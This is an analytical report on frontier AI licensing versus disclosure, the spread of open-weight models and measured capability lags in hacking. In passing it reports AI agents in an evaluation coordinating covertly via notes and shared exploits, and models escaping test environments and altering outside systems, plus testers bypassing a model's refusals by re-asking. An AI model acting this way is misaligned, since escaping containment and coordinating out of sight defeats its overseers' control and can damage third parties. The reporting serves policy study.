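# Can a National Licence for Frontier AI Work When Models Are Downloadable and Rivals Are Abroad?

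## Permission and disclosure as two ways to regulate frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Since 2023, some legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed that developers should need official permission to train or release such a model. Critics reply that a national licence cannot hold back capabilities that foreign companies can build and anyone can download. A milder rule requires developers to disclose what they know about a model but lets them train and release it without permission.

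### Weights, open and closed

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and often months of work. Running the finished model takes far less, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do it.

The leading American developers mostly sell access to closed models. They keep the weights on servers they control, and customers use the models over the internet. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or alter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it, including by training it further to remove its safeguards. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all release open-weight models.

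Nobody can recall a model's published weights, because each download is a complete copy that works without any contact with the developer. If the developer deletes the original, or a court orders a hosting site to remove it, the copies on private disks and on servers in other countries still work, and their owners can pass them on. An authority that wants to keep an open-weight model out of circulation therefore has to act before publication, whereas it can order the withdrawal of a closed model after release.

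### Permission and disclosure

The United States has long experience of both kinds of rule. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, is a disclosure law. Before a federal agency carries out or approves a project with significant environmental effects, it must study those effects and publish the study. The Act does not dictate the agency's decision. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an agency may go ahead with a harmful project once it has properly examined the harm. Courts do sometimes halt work until an agency finishes its study.

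Drug and aircraft law, by contrast, require permission first. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and a manufacturer may not put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design.

An AI disclosure duty, such as the one in California's SB 53, is a legal duty to report or publish information about a model, its risks or incidents, with no approval needed to proceed. A licence is official permission that a developer must have before training a model or making it available. Disclosure works through the people who read the reports, such as customers, researchers and legislators, and if none of them acts, the danger remains. A licence lets officials block a dangerous model themselves, but it makes their job much harder, because they could mistakenly keep a useful model from everybody or give official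 approval to a dangerous one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued first for disclosure and then for permission. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and that a binding law drafted then could easily have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, expecting the disclosures to provide evidence for more precise rules later. By mid-2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. According to an Anthropic company page also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

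### Training licences and release licences

A training licence applies before the model exists, so officials cannot test the model and must instead judge the application by how much computation the developer plans to use, how its previous model behaved, and how well it guards its networks. To enforce the licence, the state has to know where the large clusters of AI chips are and what their owners run on them, and be able to stop a training run. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. A training licence is the most direct legal means of pacing, and both the licence and the definition are limited to one jurisdiction.

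A release licence applies to a finished model, which officials or an outside laboratory can test. The state needs access to the model, people competent to examine it, and the power to stop the developer from launching a service or publishing the weights, but it does not need to locate any data centres.

A release licence does not cover what happens before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics had already called internal deployment, a company's own use of an unreleased model, a blind spot in many governance proposals. She also describes how two OpenAI security researchers explained a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They traced it to autonomous agents that, during an evaluation of an unreleased model, had begun leaving notes for one another and sharing partial exploits. A release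 licence would not yet have applied to that model, and it would not stop someone who stole the weights from the developer's servers.

A disclosure duty requires less from the state than either licence. Officials must be able to identify the developer and punish a false or missing report, but they need no power over the model itself.

### Proposals for a permission requirement

Licensing entered the American debate in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing by an independent oversight body. Congress passed no such law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on disclosure instead, requiring developers of the very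 largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that government should have legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models. The proposal would apply to developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) to train, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a company is a covered developer, the general term for a developer that a given law applies to and can be enforced against. In the full framework, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

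A qualified third party would have to test covered models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or deter its deployment, with civil penalties that scale with the company's global revenue and rise for repeat violations. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

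This may not amount to a licence. A licence keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, whereas a veto lets it go on sale unless an official objects. Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests a licence, but "block or deter" would also fit a veto, or even a system of fines after the event. The choice would matter in an understaffed agency, because a backlog would delay models under a licence but let them through under a veto.

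OpenAI published its own federal blueprint on 2 June 2026, which is closer to the disclosure side. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of the blueprint, that the evaluator OpenAI proposes could not block a deployment, whereas Anthropic would give government that power. Altman had asked for stronger regulation in 2023.

The furthest-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Outlawing these systems is stricter than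 licensing them. The bill has not become law.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for federal legislation. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, summarises the principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

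- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed third parties would test models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, on the pattern of bank supervision.
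- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

Anthropic's June proposal concerned deployment. The November principles in effect add a training licence, and they would require the state to know much more about what happens inside a company. An inspector can tell from outside whether a model is on sale, but only someone with inside access can check whether its developer is using it to design a successor. The waiting period therefore depends heavily on the embedded evaluators.

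Anthropic has voluntarily begun a weaker version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports an experimental wait of 14 days and a delay of at least six weeks before the company starts the main training of its next model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone loses that time to its competitors, but a law would make its American competitors wait too.

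### The United States position in December 2026

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. The United States has only a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and a handful of state disclosure laws.

Before Trump signed the order, some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump declined to sign an earlier version on 21 May. He said that the country was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", as quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The draft had asked for up to ninety days of review. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the signed order allowed thirty, after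 industry representatives argued that the longer review would slow their releases.

Under section 3(a) of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". Biological risk and loss of control are not part of the test. Under section 3(b), developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are therefore counted back from that limited release, which may come well before the public one.

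The disclaimer in section 3(c) begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" and then lists mandatory licensing, preclearance and permitting requirements for the development, publication, release or distribution of new AI models. Section 3 therefore gives nobody the power to create a licence, but the clause does not prohibit one on another legal basis, so Tech Policy Press goes too far in reading it as explicitly forbidding an FDA for AI. Section 5(a) preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The administration used such authority the same month, when it imposed an export licence requirement on two of Anthropic's Claude models.

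The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary design leaves gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if officials define the covered models too narrowly. At a White House meeting on 4 August, the leading companies agreed to a detailed framework that the administration has not made public. Nolan's sources describe it as covering closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, and open-weight models appear to fall outside it. If so, the review does not cover the Chinese releases that worry Washington most.

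Some observers think the review is less voluntary than it looks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime", and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) used almost the same words in October. Some evidence supports this view. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of entities vetted by the federal government. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find a request hard to refuse, but it can refuse without breaking the order, a freedom that an applicant for a drug licence does not have.

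The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Its six signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) are all American. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Amodei told reporters it was only a start.

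Every scheme described here binds only the developers it covers, and some companies that can build or publish a powerful model will not be among them. A rule loses effect when activity or users shift to developers or models it does not reach, which is usually called leakage. Licences and disclosure duties may differ in how much of their value they keep when this happens. A licence is supposed to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, and a single uncovered developer who publishes the weights might be enough to defeat it. A disclosure duty produces a separate report from each covered developer, so nine companies' reports can still be read when a tenth files none, though they may be of little help if the danger comes from the tenth.

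## The argument that foreign and downloadable models defeat a licence

A licence can "bind" in at least four senses, and it can succeed in one of them while failing in another:

1. It binds conduct if a covered developer acts differently because of it, for example by running more tests or postponing a launch.
2. It binds a model if that particular model stays off the market.
3. It binds a capability if nobody can get that capability from any model. The capability might be finding unknown flaws in software, or guiding a novice through the making of a virus.
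4. It binds harm if less harm occurs than would have occurred without it.

The export licence requirement of June 2026 had clear effects in the first two senses, because it bound Anthropic's conduct and two of its models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide. The requirement bound a capability only if no equally capable model was available elsewhere, and it reduced harm only if someone planning an attack had to give up or use a worse tool.

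Developers can fully obey a licensing law that still prevents very little harm. Suppose officials refuse to license a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. The developer complies, and the model never goes on sale. A month later, a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that is just as good. A criminal gang downloads it and breaks into a hospital it had already planned to attack, so refusing the licence has only delayed the attack by a month.

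A licence can also reduce harm without making any capability scarcer. If officials require a developer to repair a faulty containment system before they approve its model, the public still gets the model, but the repair may have prevented an accident.

### The five premises

The argument against a national licence has five premises:

1. A licence binds only the developers that the state can reach.
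2. Developers beyond its reach soon have models of comparable capability.
3. They release those models in a form that nobody can recall.
4. People who would do harm switch to those models.
5. Covered developers lose business to competitors abroad, or move abroad themselves.

The conclusion is that a licence costs a great deal and prevents little.

Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, expects other countries to keep producing frontier models and writes that "open-weight models released abroad will be accessible online". He argues that American companies would bear the cost of compliance while foreign competitors faced fewer constraints. Drawing a parallel with the debate over encrypted messaging, he also argues that limits on the big American providers would hardly hinder "determined bad actors", who could find similar capabilities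 elsewhere. His other objections, that federal reviews are slow and that political disputes could hold up a company's products, would apply even if there were no foreign developers.

The first premise is nearly self-evident, although a state can sometimes reach a foreign developer indirectly, through the developer's customers or chip suppliers. The second is an empirical claim that predates the current Chinese models. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argued that controlling which advanced systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

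Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make the case at more length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, they write, but AI has no such physical bottleneck because the core techniques are well known, and adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months. Amodei disagrees about the bottleneck, arguing in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models for Anthropic that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. But he accepts that Chinese developers can come within a few months of the American frontier through distillation, training one model on the outputs of a more capable one.

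Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fits both the second and the third premise. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that, by independent measures, it is within one generation of American frontier models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that anyone with a copy of an openly released model can, without the developer's knowledge, combine it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or build it into an autonomous agent. Observers have speculated since January 2025 that China's government would eventually force its companies to keep their models closed, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the open releases have continued. The third premise therefore holds for now, though the government could still restrict open releases.

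The argument would have some force even if foreign developers never reached the frontier. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* points out that once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. By her account, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough for the job. An authority that wanted to keep that capability out of circulation would have to watch more developers every year. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such an effort to become steadily more intrusive, with government deciding which AI research and products people may share.

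Most of the evidence that users switch models concerns ordinary customers, very few of whom are planning an attack. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of the traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In 2026 they had roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models. Software developers evidently do change models when another one suits them better.

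An attacker has different reasons to switch, some of them stronger. Nobody monitors a model that runs on the attacker's own machines, so a careful attacker might choose an open-weight model even if a somewhat better closed one were on sale. The main obstacle is hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running Kimi K3. Most people will therefore use a model of that size through a cloud company, which can check who its customers are and keep logs.

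Users can run smaller models without a company hosting them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that tools such as Ollama already run compressed models on consumer hardware, and expects that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push users to offshore providers and unmonitored machines. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Most of those employees were not criminals, and a workplace rule is much weaker than a law, but the survey suggests that a ban on a useful tool is hard to enforce.

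The fifth premise depends on how quickly a model loses its value. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (26 June 2026), writes that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release. After that, competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay is expensive. Domestic open-weight developers might suffer most. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that closed developers can comply with a licence more easily because they control how people use their models. If so, a national licence might discourage open-weight releases at home without affecting foreign ones.

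### The case for restrictions despite leakage

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* for mandatory safety assessments and a ban on any model that fails, including open-weight ones. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who predicts that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that gun bans have greatly improved public safety around the world.

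MacCarthy also doubts that criminals would always find a banned model easy to get. They would need a hosting site or a cloud company, he writes, and those services "can be reached by a US ban". He concedes that a ban would leave a gap for "offshore facilities and AI companies and customers outside of US jurisdiction".

The comparison with guns is only partly apt, because an owner whose gun is seized no longer has it, whereas a file may have thousands of copies. But MacCarthy needs only the weaker claim that some would-be attackers lack the skill or persistence to get around a ban. Castro's point about "determined bad actors" does not cover those people. The fourth premise depends heavily on how many of them there are and how much damage they could do, and neither writer offers an estimate.

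Amodei concedes more than MacCarthy does. In his July statement for Anthropic, he calls for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but adds that "to be effective, testing would need to be global", which means the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible, at least on biological weapons. An American licence would do nothing to prevent what he fears most, that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful models, perhaps training them in secret for its own army, and use them for conquest or repression.

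### How much time a hold gains

A licence can still delay a capability that it cannot keep away for good. Suppose a closed model would go on sale in month 0 without a licence, but the authority holds it back for T months. A developer beyond the authority's reach publishes an equally capable open-weight model after a lag of L months from month 0. The public gets the capability from whichever model comes out first, so the licence delays it by the smaller of T and L.

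Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, gives the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate of the lag for cyber capabilities as four to seven months. With that range, the calculation gives these illustrative results:

| Length of the hold | Time gained if the lag is 4 months | Time gained if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
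| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Permanent refusal | 4 months | 7 months |

Holding a model back for three months delays access to its capabilities by the full three months. A permanent refusal delays access by only four to seven months, because foreign or downloadable models catch up in that time, and the developer loses all revenue from the model. Once a hold is longer than that lag, each further month costs the developer more sales without adding any delay.

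The calculation assumes that the open-weight model is as useful to an attacker as the closed one, and that the hold does not affect when the open-weight model appears. It also assumes that attackers could have used the closed model from the day it went on sale, which favours the licence. If the closed model's safeguards would have stopped them, the hold does not delay them, because they have to wait for the open-weight model, which arrives in month L with or without a hold.

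If outsiders instead learn by distillation, a hold delays them too, because they cannot copy the outputs of a model they cannot use. The open-weight model then appears in month T + L. With a three-month hold, that is seven to ten months after month 0, rather than four to seven. The hold therefore delays even attackers who have to wait for downloadable weights by three months. A permanent refusal would keep the capability from them until someone found another route to it.

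There is some evidence that distillation matters in practice. The Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that the government had evidence that Moonshot improperly used American models to build its latest one. But distillation is probably not the only way to catch up. If outsiders could match the model on their own in M months, the time gained is the smaller of T and M. If M were 12 months, for example, a permanent refusal would gain a year. It would gain less if outsiders could distil a similar model from another company, or if some approved early users passed on the outputs.

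Distillation also affects how much the hold costs the developer. If outsiders work independently and lag by four to seven months, a developer normally has that long to sell its model before an equally good one is free to download. A three-month hold leaves it one to four months, which is the loss Ball warns about. If outsiders depend on distillation, the developer starts selling three months late but keeps its full lead over them.

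The value of a few months depends on what defenders can do in that time. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She would use it to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, build defensive software with the best models, and stockpile protective equipment against pandemics. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licensing but agree that testing before deployment could help by giving defenders more time. Three months may be enough to repair flaws in widely used software if its maintainers get early access to the model. But three months is far too short for biological defence if Amodei is right that defending against a new engineered virus would take years even in the best case.

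### Accidents and misuse

The fourth premise is about misuse, in which a person picks a model in order to do harm. A model might also cause an accident by escaping from a test environment or acting against its developer's intentions during internal use, and the likelihood of that depends on how the particular company trains and contains its models. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. If one company becomes more careful, the accidents it avoids do not move to another company the way a customer does.

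In an invented example, five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a serious accident over some period. The probability that all five avoid one is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one accident is 41%. A perfect licence covering four of the developers would remove all of their risk, reducing the chance of an accident to the fifth developer's 10%.

Suppose an attacker has a 41% chance of success with each of the five models. A licence that keeps four of them away from the attacker does not reduce that chance, because the attacker can use the fifth.

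| Developers under a perfect licence | Chance of at least one accident | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 41% |
| One | 34% | 41% |
| Two | 27% | 41% |
| Three | 19% | 41% |
| Four | 10% | 41% |
| Five | 0% | 0% |

These figures are illustrative, and both columns depend on extreme assumptions. The attacker may not be able to switch models so easily. If the fifth model needs hardware that the attacker has an 80% chance of obtaining, a licence over the other four reduces the chance of a successful attack from 41% to 33%. A real licence would not remove all accident risk. If it halved the risk at the four covered developers, the chance of at least one accident would be 27%.

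The developers' risks may not be independent either. Companies that use similar training methods may share the same flaws and have accidents together. In the extreme case, where either all five have an accident or none does, the chance of an accident is 10% with or without a licence over four of them. The fifth developer might also become more dangerous as it hurried to take advantage of the customers and revenue moving to it. Its risk would have to rise from 10% to 41% to cancel the whole benefit of a perfect licence over the other four.

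In 2026, such accidents happened at both American and Chinese developers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* says the OpenAI breach at Hugging Face exposed flaws in the controls meant to contain a frontier model during testing. MacCarthy describes a similar case at Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. He adds that the Chinese model Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site.

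All three incidents happened during testing, so a release licence alone would not achieve the reduction in the example. Meta's accident began when Irregular, the outside company running the test, made a configuration mistake. A licence that required more outside testing would create more opportunities for such mistakes unless it also set standards for the testers.

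## How soon downloadable models catch up

The second premise, that developers beyond a licence's reach soon have comparable models, is testable. Uren (2026) made one of the strongest statements of it in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writing in June that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier. In July, government testers in London and Washington found that open-weight models were still well behind the leading models at hacking.

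### The UK AI Security Institute's study

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro (April 2026), with earlier closed American models. For each open-weight model, the testers looked for an earlier closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the two release dates.

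The testers began with 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. A technical person who knows little about security could do 18 of them, while eight would normally take an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

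The testers also used simulated networks, in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The main network, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for hacking even when new. The published lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro was further behind on the long attack. The strongest closed models of July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

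A long attack can magnify a small difference in reliability. If one model succeeds at each step 98% of the time and another 95%, they will look similar on short tasks, but the first would complete a 32-step attack 52% of the time and the second only 19%. UK AISI still treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results, because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep to a long plan. The networks are also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody defends them and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

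UK AISI's earlier internal tests, on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had since narrowed. UK AISI did not predict that it would keep narrowing, because two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had just shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model at its release.

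The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. The last column below gives the average cost of the tasks that both the open-weight model and its paired closed model solved every time.

| Model | Network attack using 100 million tokens (fragments of text) | One narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
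| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

At these advertised prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one run with Opus. The extra attempts would help on tasks the model sometimes solves, but not if it stalls at the same step every time. V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally made it refuse a task, but the testers got around that by asking again.

### Estimates of the general lag

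The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the leading model since January. For each day up to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favours open-weight models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher. Under the 5% rule, the average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 had been three months, so the general lag grew slightly while the lag in hacking shrank.

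The newest figures, from 3 December, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It measures how many days each new open-weight model came after the first publicly available closed model to score as high on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Moonshot, the open-weight developer closest to the frontier, is Chinese, so an American licence could not directly bind it.

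Some observers expected the lag to have disappeared by now. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, predicted the date by extending the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index. But when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed at just under five months. On the predicted day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on a related index. Still, the forecast was not absurd, because Willison (2026) reported in October, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the new Kimi had scored higher on the main index than every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5.

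### Hacking ability since July

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. The testers also asked the models to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows the most each model could do. A criminal may find K3 more useful than a stronger model whose public version refuses to help.

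By October the best open-weight model for hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It scored 160 on a hacking version of the Epoch index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That put it above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below two April models, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months, but caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 had come close to the April models whose jump UK AISI was unsure anyone would repeat. By then Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171.

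A model half a year behind can still be used to do serious damage. Software companies often publish a security fix some time before it reaches users, and the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. In an October test summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. For this kind of attack, open-weight models may not need to close the gap, though Uren was wrong that they already had.

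Estimates for other abilities fall within much the same range. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and favours open models, calculates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones. The calculation uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Epoch AI has also tested visual reasoning with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

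| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, November 2026 | General | 64 days |

### Why the lag is hard to read

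These estimates do not all measure the lag between the same points. UK AISI counts up to the day an open-weight model comes out, while Mantell and Stewart count up to the day of the comparison. Under the second method, the lag grows as time passes without a new release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, grew from 64 days to 93 in the month after Moonshot published its weights. The apparent change in the hacking lag between July and October may therefore partly reflect this difference in method.

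Both methods also start from an open-weight model and look back, so they can only count capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. They miss the cases where catching up takes longest. Someone deciding in April whether to hold back Claude Mythos Preview would have wanted to know when a downloadable model would equal it. On Epoch AI's hacking index, none had done so six months later.

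A hold on release would make the measured gap shorter than the real one. Suppose officials delay a finished model by three months, and a foreign developer publishes an equally good one five months after the first was ready. The release dates would be only two months apart, although the foreign developer took five months to catch up.

Benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can tune models to tests whose questions are public, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as making graphics and analysing data, and Mantell and Stewart report that the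 open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. Public scores therefore probably understate the lag, and a hold might gain more time than they suggest.

Leading developers do not always release their best models, as Epoch AI and Raschka both point out. This hardly affects misuse by the public, because nobody outside the company can use an unreleased model. But it means foreign developers may be further behind the true frontier than published estimates of the lag suggest, which matters for a training licence and for the race that Amodei fears.

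The lag may also differ between dangers, and UK AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other capabilities. In biology, it may be more useful to ask when a downloadable model becomes good enough to help a novice. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes an experiment in which non-experts planned a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan as those who had only the internet. If open-weight models have improved at biology as fast as they have in general, they probably reached that level during 2026, and a licence imposed now would be too late to keep that capability from anyone. But they may not have kept that pace in biology, because developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data.

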